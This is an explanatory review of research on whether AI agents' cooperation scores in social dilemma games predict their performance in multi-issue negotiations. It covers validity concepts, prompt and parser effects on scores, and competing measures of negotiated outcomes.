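# Do cooperation scores from simple social dilemma games predict how well AI agents negotiate?

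## The two kinds of test and the question of validity

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. For example, two countries that each keep up trade barriers face a social dilemma, as do fishing fleets that share a stock of fish. Economists and psychologists study these dilemmas using simple games played for points or money, and researchers now give the same games to AI agents. An agent's cooperation score is the share of its choices in one or more of these games that are cooperative.

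Interest in cooperation scores has grown because AI agents have started to do business. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes agents that negotiate contracts, buy supplies and resolve disputes for the people they represent. Much of this work involves negotiating several terms at once, which is very different from playing the games, so a high cooperation score may not mean that an agent will do it well.

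### The prisoner's dilemma

The best known of the games is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence.

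Experimenters usually replace the prison terms with points. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Affonso gives language models the same payoffs. Staying silent counts as cooperating, and confessing counts as defecting.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (partner gets 3) | 0 (partner gets 5) |
| Player defects | 5 (partner gets 0) | 1 (partner gets 1) |

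Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Defecting is still better when a player is unsure what the partner will do. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), which is 1 + q more. But if both players defect, each earns 1 point, when each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

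The argument applies to a one-shot game, in which partners play only once and so can't reward or punish each other's choices later. When the game repeats with no known end, a partner can answer defection with defection, and Axelrod showed that cooperating can then benefit a player. In theory, this reason to cooperate disappears if both players know which round is last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

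### How a language model plays

A language-model agent consists of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ordinary code that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the prompt, passes it to the model and turns the answer into an action. The experimenter describes the game to the agent in words. Affonso's prompt includes the four payoffs, neutral labels for the two moves, such as Option J and Option F, a list of both players' earlier moves and a request for a choice. The harness then reads the letter in the answer and adds up the points.

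Instructions and rules differ between experiments, and so do the scores. The 25 models Affonso tested cooperated at rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent over ten-round games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each model to maximise its own points. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that is close to telling it to defect, and all the recent models they tested defected almost every time. A cooperation score therefore describes an agent under particular instructions in a particular game, and may not hold under different instructions or in a different game.

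### A negotiation over several terms

In a multi-issue negotiation, the parties bargain over several terms at once and may value them differently. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tests language models by having them negotiate a job offer, with one agent as the hiring manager and another as the candidate. Each agent has a private table of the points it earns for each option on each issue, and its score is the sum of its points across the issues. The agents take turns sending a message in plain language along with a formal proposal for the whole contract.

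Suppose remote working gives the candidate 40 points and takes 10 from the manager, while an early start gives the manager 40 and takes 10 from the candidate. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gains 15 points. If the candidate gets all the remote working and the manager gets the early start, each gains 30. Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade across issues logrolling. Each party gives way on the issue that matters less to it in return for the one that matters more. Neither party can find the trade from its own table alone, because half of the information is in the other party's table.

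The task differs from the prisoner's dilemma in its structure, and not only in its length:

- There are many possible deals. The prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has language models negotiate over five issues with four options each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 deals.
- Priorities are hidden. Both players of the prisoner's dilemma can see the whole payoff table. In one private score sheet from *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the best option on one issue is worth 44 points out of a possible 100, and the best option on each of three others only 10. The other parties have to work out which issue is which.
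- The parties talk. The robbers sit in separate cells, whereas negotiators can ask, explain, bluff and mislead.
- A party can refuse. In a two-party negotiation each side can turn down any offer and take its reservation value, which is what it gets if there is no deal and so the least it should accept. (With more parties, a deal may need only a set number of acceptances, so a lone objector can lose.)
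- An agreement usually binds. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* the first deal to pass ends the negotiation, with no later chance to back out.

The right to refuse changes the players' incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a prisoner's dilemma with a third move, opting out, which gives both players a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If opting out is worth 2 points and mutual defection is worth 1, a player who expects the partner to defect does better to opt out. Defection no longer dominates, so the argument that made the game a dilemma no longer holds.

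Binding agreements matter at least as much, and for these there is direct evidence from language models. Tewolde and colleagues let models propose and vote on contracts before playing, with payments that depended on each player's move. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the same models' average payoff across four social dilemmas was 7 without contracts and 80 with them. Someone who had seen only the games without contracts would have badly underestimated what the models could achieve together when agreements were binding.

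Another example from the encyclopedia shows that the two tasks can still be similar. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would most like to have two caps. If each must decide separately whether to hand over a cap, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both know which trade would benefit them, and they are unsure only whether the other will go through with it. In a job negotiation, the contract largely removes that doubt, but the two sides must still find out what each other wants, which Bill and Rose already know.

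### Reliability and the kinds of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains what is needed to draw conclusions from a test score. It gives the example of an employer who tests workers with blocks to predict something that matters at work. To check the prediction, an investigator measures that outcome independently in the same workers and correlates it with their scores. Validation is harder when a test is meant to assess a quality, such as anxiety, that has no single agreed measure. The tester then needs several kinds of evidence to defend an interpretation of the score. Cooperativeness is a quality of this sort. The terms below have since become standard, and each applies here.

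- Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or trivially rewords it. A cooperation score that changes when Option J becomes Option A is unreliable.
- Construct validity is how far a test measures the quality it is named after. The score lacks it if an agent "cooperates" because it misread the payoffs.
- Convergent validity is how far different measures of the same quality agree. Agents that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma should also pay into a common pot when a different game offers one.
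- Discriminant validity is how far a test stays distinct from tests of other qualities. A cooperation score that ranks agents just as a mathematics exam does would fail.
- Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a separate outcome of interest, such as the deals the same agents later reach over a job contract.
- Incremental validity is what a test adds to a forecast that other measures already allow. The score has it if, among equally capable agents, the more cooperative ones negotiate better deals.

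Discriminant validity is easy to neglect. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a classic example, an American test of "social intelligence" with parts on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states. Scores on these parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48. The data gave no grounds for treating social intelligence as a separate quality.

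Campbell and Fiske also warned that a score reflects the testing method as well as the trait. Scores from two social dilemma games may correlate because both games measure cooperativeness, or because both use a short prompt with a table of points and a forced choice. A negotiation shares much less of that format, so it is a stricter check on whether the scores measure cooperativeness than another game would be.

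Few makers of language-model tests have fully applied such standards. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, 31.2 per cent compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

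### The claim under test

The claim can now be put exactly: across agents, a higher cooperation score goes with better negotiated outcomes, beyond what general capability already predicts. In the simplest statistical form, for each agent i,

outcomeᵢ = a + b × cooperationᵢ + c × capabilityᵢ + errorᵢ

and the claim is that b is greater than zero. The outcome may be one party's gain or the gain of all together, and b need not be the same for both.

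It is hard to show that scores predict negotiation across agents, because each agent supplies only one point to the comparison, even if it plays thousands of games. With the six models in *CoopEval*, a simple correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With Affonso's 25 models, it would have to exceed about 0.40. Models from the same developer also resemble each other too much to count as fully separate cases.

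The clause about capability is needed because a cooperation score could predict negotiation results merely by tracking how capable the agents are. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that model size predicts benchmark results so strongly that statistical estimates of supposedly distinct abilities tend to measure size instead. Suppose capability correlates at 0.6 with the cooperation score and at 0.7 with negotiation results, and nothing else connects the two. They will still correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but the score will not improve predictions for anyone who already knows how capable the agents are. Differences in capability can also hide a real benefit of cooperativeness. In *CoopEval*, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while newer models hardly cooperated at all. If the newer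 models also negotiate better, the raw correlation could be negative even where cooperativeness helps.

Evaluators have practical reasons to hope that game scores predict negotiation. A game needs only a short prompt and a one-word answer, which a few lines of code can score. A negotiation takes many turns and a counterpart, and its difficulty rises with the counterpart's strength (*PieArena*, 2026). In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) propose games as a quick screen before costly deployment, and they measured large savings in time and computation.

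A cooperation score could also plausibly predict how well an agent negotiates. The game is meant to measure a disposition, meaning what an agent tends to do when several actions are open to it. An agent disposed to give up points for a larger common gain might also be frank about its priorities and ready to concede where it would lose little. But a good deal also requires capability, meaning what an agent is able to do when it tries, and the prisoner's dilemma tests almost none of the capability that negotiation needs. For example, players don't have to infer another party's priorities from its offers. A generous agent could still settle halfway on every issue, for 15 points each where 30 were available. Affonso's data also give some reason for doubt, since the models that cooperated most did not demand less in simple bargaining games.

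Negotiations also differ from one another. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) compared several automated methods on generated games and on cases from climate talks, and no method was best on all of them. A cooperation score might therefore predict results in one negotiation but not in another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues more broadly that toy experiments with current models cannot give robust evidence about advanced agents in real settings.

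A psychological test can seem sound when given to language models and still fail to predict their behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The answers were fairly stable under light rewording, though much less so when the answer options were reversed, and scores on related questionnaires correlated as theory predicted. The models then did real tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters. The questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour on these tasks, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative. A social dilemma game is closer to behaviour than an attitude questionnaire because it records a choice with points attached, but only a comparison with actual negotiations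 can show how much closer.

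## What a cooperation score from a one-shot game records

A prompt gives a model the rules of the game, the model answers, and code reads the answer to produce the published cooperation score. At each step, something other than concern for the partner can produce a "cooperate".

### The prompt

A prompt sets out the rules and usually a goal, and one sentence about the goal can reverse the score. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, gave five models a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They called the moves L and R, and told the models that their final reward would be their total points. Four of the models cooperated in the opening round of all 50 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41. When the experimenters added "Maximize your own number of points," Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5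 Pro switched to defecting almost every time. When they added "Be a saint" instead, four of the five models always cooperated.

The original prompt equated the reward with points but never told the models to pursue it, so each model had to supply its own goal. A model might cooperate under that prompt because it favours joint gains, or because it infers that the experimenter does. Once a prompt states a goal, as the sentence about maximising points does, the score partly records how well the model follows instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), prompts that asked for a collective attitude produced substantially more cooperative strategies in every model than prompts that asked for a selfish one.

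Naming the game in the prompt can also affect the score, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma. One prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) names the game and adds that both players defect at the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own move. The paper counts this as a confound, since the prompt supplies the textbook answer. Other experimenters hide the name. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the moves are called Blue and Yellow.

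A model may still recognise the game from its payoffs. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model without extra training played textbook games perfectly but did much worse on newly generated payoff tables. The model apparently recalled which move goes with which game. Such recall could raise or lower a cooperation score, since textbooks recommend defection in the one-shot game and often praise cooperation in the repeated one.

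### The model's reasons

A model that understands the rules and plays only to maximize its own points may still cooperate because it predicts that its partner will. That prediction gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator earns more, but a cooperation score may also include games where it does. In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues used, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the partner shares, investing earns 10 and holding back earns 6. If the partner keeps everything, investing earns 0 and holding back earns 4. When the partner shares with probability s, investing earns 10s on average and holding back earns 6s + 4(1 − s). An entirely selfish investor therefore invests whenever s is above one half, and the score counts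 this as cooperation.

A model may also believe that its partner reasons as it does. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the partner will make the same choice as the model with probability p. The expected payoff is then 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because an agent's choice is evidence of what a similar agent will choose, but causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't cause the partner to do anything.

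Many models reason in the evidential way when the prompt mentions how similar their partner is to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score for their partner. When the prompt left similarity out, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose from 0 to 100 per cent, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini did not change its behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further. In their written reasoning, the models cited their own points and the likelihood that similar agents choose alike, but rarely the common good. Some cooperated even when the prompt described the similarity score as unavailable.

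*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, reports a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves. They were responding to an inferred link between the two players' policies rather than showing loyalty to their own kind, since the partner's identity had no added effect. A score from self-play, where an agent meets copies of itself, may therefore overstate how much the agent will cooperate with a different agent in cross-play.

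A model that misunderstands the payoffs can also appear cooperative. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) described the payoffs as penalties to keep low. A player who defects gets a penalty of 6 if the partner defects and 0 if the partner cooperates. A player who cooperates gets a penalty of 10 if the partner defects and 2 if the partner cooperates. A selfish model that mistook these penalties for rewards would "cooperate" every time, because cooperating has the higher number whatever the partner does. The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake easy, because they listed penalties but set the goal of maximising a reward.

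### The parser and the average

The parser is the part of the harness that reads the model's answer. If it can't find a move, the harness has to prompt the model again, discard the turn or fill in a default. A default of "cooperate" raises the score of a model that fails to answer, and a default of "defect" lowers it. Han and colleagues' code prompts the model up to two more times before recording a defection, and they required these defaults to make up no more than 2 per cent of each run.

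Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found a much larger problem in their own published results. Their first release covered seven models and 1,855 games, including a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, a bluffing game and a sealed-bid auction. They had capped each response at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini often used all of these on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. The parser then filled in a fixed move without raising an error, and that move looked the same as a real choice in the results file.

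In the prisoner's dilemma, the code recorded empty answers as defection. Kimi K2 returned empty answers on 1,498 of its 1,920 turns (78 per cent), so it looked like a habitual defector. Across all the models, recorded cooperation declined to 76 per cent as the game went on. Among real answers, it started at about 94 per cent and was still at 89 per cent in the last five rounds. In the auction, the code replaced empty answers with the bid that theory recommends, so Kimi K2 looked like an ideal bidder even though it had mostly failed to bid.

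The false moves also distorted the results of models that answered every time. In the bluffing game, easy wins against opponents whose moves came from the parser raised these models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, their opponents' forced defections lowered their ratings by 116 to 144 points.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their main finding after the correction. The first release had reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at the bluffing game and skill at judging a partner's confidence, which suggested a trade-off between the two. With the false moves removed, they could compare only four models. The correlation was −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to +0.85, and no result from four models could have reached significance on their test. They also withdrew their evidence of discriminant validity, which had relied on the auction to show that the other games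 measured more than general strategic competence.

To fix this, they checked every recorded move against the model's raw answer and published the transcripts with the invalid moves marked. Without such a check, readers can't tell how many of the moves behind a cooperation score the model actually made.

An average cooperation score can also hide how a model's choices depend on its partner. A score of 50 per cent might come from a model that chooses at random, or from one that always cooperates with cooperators and never with defectors. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models play 16 rounds against copies of themselves and against simple programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated with their copies in every round. Against a program that always defected, most models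 scored about 30 of the 32 points available, which required defecting in nearly every round.

### The same agents with and without enforceable agreements

*CoopEval* shows how far a score can depend on the rules of the game. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, Tewolde and colleagues used two other dilemmas. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. A player gets back only half of each point they put in, so keeping it always earns more. Yet all three end up with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Two sellers at 5 earn 5 each, but one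 who drops to 4 earns 6. Undercutting by 1 also earns more from any other shared price above 2.

The prompts did not name the games, and the recent models defected in one-shot play whether or not they reasoned before answering. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four arrangements to the same games.

- Repetition has the same partners meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
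- Reputation gives each player new partners every round, along with a record of what those partners did recently. A fuller version also shows how their earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation lets players hand their move to a third party with a published plan. The plan might be to cooperate if everyone delegates and to defect otherwise.
- Contracts are the binding payment agreements described earlier.

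The models proposed and voted on the mediators, as they did with the contracts. The table gives their average payoff in each game, from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates).

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 89 | 36 | 33 | 59 |
| Reputation | 41 | 67 | 4 | 17 | 32 |
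| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 43 | 2 | 10 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 81 | 67 | 47 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 78 | 71 | 88 | 80 |

Each combination of models ran only three times, so the averages are more dependable than any single match. On average, the same agents, with the same selfish goal, went from almost no cooperation to a great deal once they could enforce agreements.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the partner gets 0. Suppose a contract transfers 2 points from a lone defector to the partner. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0. A selfish agent therefore cooperates, because cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The models' written reasons fit this account, since they mostly concerned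 their own payoff and the other players' best responses. These reasons are weaker evidence than the payoff calculation, because another model classified them and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

The older GPT-4o had the highest one-shot cooperation score of the six models, but the lowest average payoff under both kinds of enforceable agreement, contracts (45) and mediation (24). Much of its apparent cooperativeness was probably noise. In some answers it worked out that one move was always better, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Kundu and colleagues also found it mixing the two moves at every level of similarity. This is evidence from only one old model, but it suggests that a high one-shot score should not be read as goodwill.

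### Why other experiments find high cooperation

Models defected almost universally in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games, whereas other researchers report high cooperation scores for recent models in repeated games. Repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Pal and colleagues found almost full cooperation in the opening round, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun's corrected figures are around 90 per cent. Models cooperated in the vast majority of cases in the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). In *CoopEval*, repetition alone raised the payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 10 to 77 on the scale above.

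The prospect of future rounds doesn't explain all of the models' cooperation. In one experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, so nobody could reward or punish a choice in the last one. GPT-5 defected in that round, but the other four models cooperated to the end. They may have done so out of concern for the partner, because of a pattern learned in training, or because they missed the significance of the last round. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 played the same strategy whether the game had a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of ending after each round, which looks more like a fixed habit than a calculation about the future.

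The effect of the stated goal is less clear. Pal and colleagues' instruction to maximise points nearly ended cooperation in three models, even though the game was repeated. Tewolde and colleagues gave a similar instruction, but their models still cooperated a good deal in repeated play. The choice of models can't fully explain this difference, because GPT-4o took part in both experiments and behaved differently in them. One likely cause is how much the models could reason before choosing. Pal and colleagues demanded a single letter with no explanation, while Tewolde and colleagues had most models reason step by step and told them the probability of another round. A model that works through a repeated game can find that cooperating earns more in the long run, while one that must answer at once may take "maximise" as a cue to defect.

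What these scores measure therefore depends on the game's setup. A one-shot game with a selfish goal mostly tests whether a model finds and plays the dominant move. If no goal is given, the score depends on what goal the model assumes, and in a repeated game it also reflects how the model responds to its partner's past behavior. Even the same arrangement can give very different results across games. In *CoopEval*, repetition gave results of 89 in the trust game and 33 in the public goods game.

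### How stable the scores are

The score can be very steady when experimenters repeat exactly the same prompt, though rewording the prompt is a much harder test. Most of the models Pal and colleagues tested made the same opening move all 50 times, partly because the researchers had chosen settings that make the output nearly deterministic.

In Lorè and Heydari's experiments, on models that are now several generations old, changing the story around a prisoner's dilemma changed how often the models cooperated. Each model played the game 300 times as a business meeting between chief executives and 300 times as a conversation between friends seeking a compromise, with the same payoffs. GPT-4 cooperated in 0 per cent of the business meetings and 98.7 per cent of the conversations between friends. Llama 2 went from 3.3 to 91.3 per cent. GPT-3.5 changed least, from 8.7 to 32.3 per cent, but only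 because it cooperated little in either story. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed these figures from the published charts.

Later work also finds that wording matters, though not equally for every model. *Playing games with Large language models* (2025) reports that play shifts systematically between cooperative and competitive depending on the design of the prompt. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested three descriptions of their bluffing game. In their corrected figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed at a rate of about 59 per cent under all three, while GPT-4o-mini went from 8 per cent under the original to 67 and 65 per cent under the other two. One rewording can therefore change which of two models bluffs more, as well as their scores. This part of their first release also contained an error, reporting that rewording eliminated bluffing because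 the analysis code had read missing data as zeros.

Han and colleagues' experiment largely avoids an objection that defenders of the scores could raise, that a sensible agent should respond to a story about friends seeking a compromise because it hints at a different goal. They multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the game strategically identical. If a penalty of 6 is better than one of 10, then 0.06 is better than 0.10 and 6,000 is better than 10,000, so an agent that cares only about the penalties should play the same way at every scale.

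None of the five models met that standard. Han and colleagues collected 200,000 decisions in ten-round games, in five languages, from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20. Cooperation shifted substantially with the size of the numbers, often in opposite directions for different models, so the average across models did not describe any of them. The size of this effect also depended on the language of the prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) likewise found that language sometimes affected play as strongly as the choice of model did. The language effect in Han and colleagues' results may not come entirely from translation, since their Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the goal differently.

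Each prompt in Han and colleagues' experiment told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more as the selfish character than as the cooperative one. When the payoffs were scaled up, Claude and Gemini cooperated more as the cooperative character. Misreading penalties as rewards could explain the unexpected result at small payoffs, because a selfish player who made that mistake would pick the cooperative move. Han and colleagues' checks confirmed that the code scored the moves correctly, but not that the models understood the game.

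Models' choices in these games are still partly predictable. Cuhel and colleagues observed each model in 5 to 10 varied scenarios and then predicted its behaviour in others, which were also games. Their method accounted for 51 per cent of the variation on average, and for 70 per cent at best.

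## How a multi-issue negotiation is run and scored

A negotiation test ends with or without a contract. Evaluators score that result in several ways, and the same agents can rank differently depending on the score used. Testing whether a cooperation score predicts negotiation performance therefore requires first specifying how performance is scored.

### From point tables to a contract

As in the job negotiation described earlier, each party starts with a private table of points and a reservation value. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models buy and sell a car. The contract has ten terms, among them the price, the delivery date, the colour and the warranty. Random weights, drawn afresh for every negotiation, set how much each party cares about each term. A party's utility for a contract is the weighted sum of its terms.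 The two parties' sums run over different ranges, so the experimenters rescale them:

normalised utility = (utility of the deal − reservation value) ÷ (utility of the best possible deal − reservation value)

A party that does no better than walking away scores 0, and one that gets everything it wants scores 1.

The agents then exchange messages and formal offers, usually reasoning in private before each one. An agent concedes when its new offer is worse for itself than its last one. The negotiation ends when one agent accepts the other's offer or walks away, or when the rounds run out. If they reach no deal, each agent gets its reservation value.

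Agents make formal offers so that the negotiation can be scored. In free conversation, code often can't distinguish a binding offer from a hypothetical price or a remark about the market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its models separate commands for sending a message, making an offer and responding to one.

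In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found that their code miscounted agreements when a small Llama model negotiated in free text. The code counted an agreement only if the word ACCEPT appeared on a line of its own, and it recorded three failures in 30 negotiations. When they read the three transcripts, two contained real agreements, and in the third an agent had accepted its own counter-proposal. They then estimated the success rate at about 97 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in an earlier run with cruder code.

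No deal can also be the right result. In some of Bergemann and colleagues' scenarios, the most the buyer can pay is less than the least the seller can accept. Both should walk away, but leading models sometimes agree to a price anyway, and scoring by the number of agreements would count those deals as successes.

### A worked example

Suppose firms A and B share a workshop and have to divide ten days of machine time and ten days of engineers' time. A day of machine time is worth 7 points to A and 3 to B. A day of engineers' time is worth 3 to A and 7 to B. Neither firm knows the other's values. Without a deal, each gets 40 points by renting elsewhere.

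If the firms split everything equally, each gets 5 × 7 + 5 × 3 = 50 points. If they trade across issues, so that A takes all the machine time and B takes all the engineers' time, each gets 70 points. If each firm instead gives up what it values most, each gets 10 × 3 = 30 points, which is worse than no deal.

A tough negotiator for A could get more than 70 points. B needs 40 points to match its reservation value, which takes about 5.7 days of engineers' time (40 ÷ 7). A can then keep the other 4.3 days and all the machine time, for about 83 points. If days can't be split, B gets six days and 42 points, and A gets 82 points.

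| Ending | A's points | B's points | A's surplus | B's surplus | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Trade across issues | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A's hard bargain | 82 | 42 | 42 | 2 | 44 |
| Backwards trade | 30 | 30 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| No deal | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six measures are in use for results like these.

- Agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. The even split and the trade count equally, and so does the backwards trade unless the evaluator checks deals against the reservation values.
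- Own surplus is what one party gains from a deal above its reservation value.
- Joint surplus is the sum of the parties' surpluses.
- Distance from the Pareto frontier measures waste. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal makes one party better off without making another worse off, and the frontier is the set of all such deals. On a graph of A's points against B's, the even split lies about 26 points from the frontier. The trade and A's hard bargain both lie on it, so the distance doesn't show who got the value.
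- The Nash product multiplies the parties' surpluses, and John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem picks the deal where it is highest. The trade has a product of 30 × 30 = 900. A's hard bargain has 42 × 2 = 84, less than the even split's 10 × 10 = 100, although its joint surplus is more than twice as large. The product makes sense only for deals that both parties should accept, since −10 × −10 is also 100.
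- The partner's satisfaction is how the other side feels about the deal and about the agent it dealt with. Evaluators have to ask for it, because the point tables don't contain it.

Four invented agents each negotiate on A's behalf ten times against the same firm B. The Splitter always halves both issues. The Giver always settles for 42 points and leaves B with 82. The Trader finds the trade seven times and fails to agree three times. The Hard Bargainer gets 82 points six times and fails to agree four times. The averages below count a failed negotiation as zero.

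| Agent | Agreement rate | Own surplus | Joint surplus | Nash product | Partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitter | 100% | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Giver | 100% | 2 | 44 | 84 | 42 |
| Trader | 70% | 21 | 42 | 630 | 21 |
| Hard Bargainer | 60% | 25.2 | 26.4 | 50.4 | 1.2 |

The Hard Bargainer has the highest own surplus, the Giver the highest joint surplus and the Trader the highest Nash product, while the Splitter and the Giver tie for the highest agreement rate. Suppose a social dilemma game ranked them, from most to least cooperative, as Giver, Splitter, Trader and Hard Bargainer. Their ranking by own surplus would be exactly the reverse. Agreement rates would roughly follow the cooperation scores, and joint surplus would show no clear pattern. From the same forty negotiations, a researcher who measured agreement rates could report that the game predicts negotiation well, while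 one who measured own surplus could report that more cooperative agents negotiate worse.

Real agents often stop near the even split. Albayaydh and Zhao gave two small Llama models almost the same problem, with values of 2 and 1 per unit, so that splitting both issues evenly yields 75 per cent of the highest possible joint value. When they reached agreement, the models averaged 75 to 84 per cent of that maximum, depending on the model and how strictly the experimenters structured the exchange. Larger models may well do better.

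### How far the measures come apart in practice

In some published results, models with similar agreement rates differ clearly in own surplus. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 models run a simulated business and haggle with suppliers. Every model reached a deal in at least 96 per cent of the negotiations it finished with honest suppliers, but the share of the bargaining range that a model kept for itself varied from 0.60 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.7. The agreement rates slightly overstate how often the models reached a deal, because they exclude the 10.9 per cent of sessions that a model opened and never returned to.

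A buyer can also close most of its deals and gain almost nothing on average. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B reached a deal about 75 per cent of the time, but its average reward was roughly zero. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.40, and a much smaller model trained for the task averaged 0.77.

Training can raise one of the two measures while lowering the other. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then reversed the drop in deals but reduced their share of the surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

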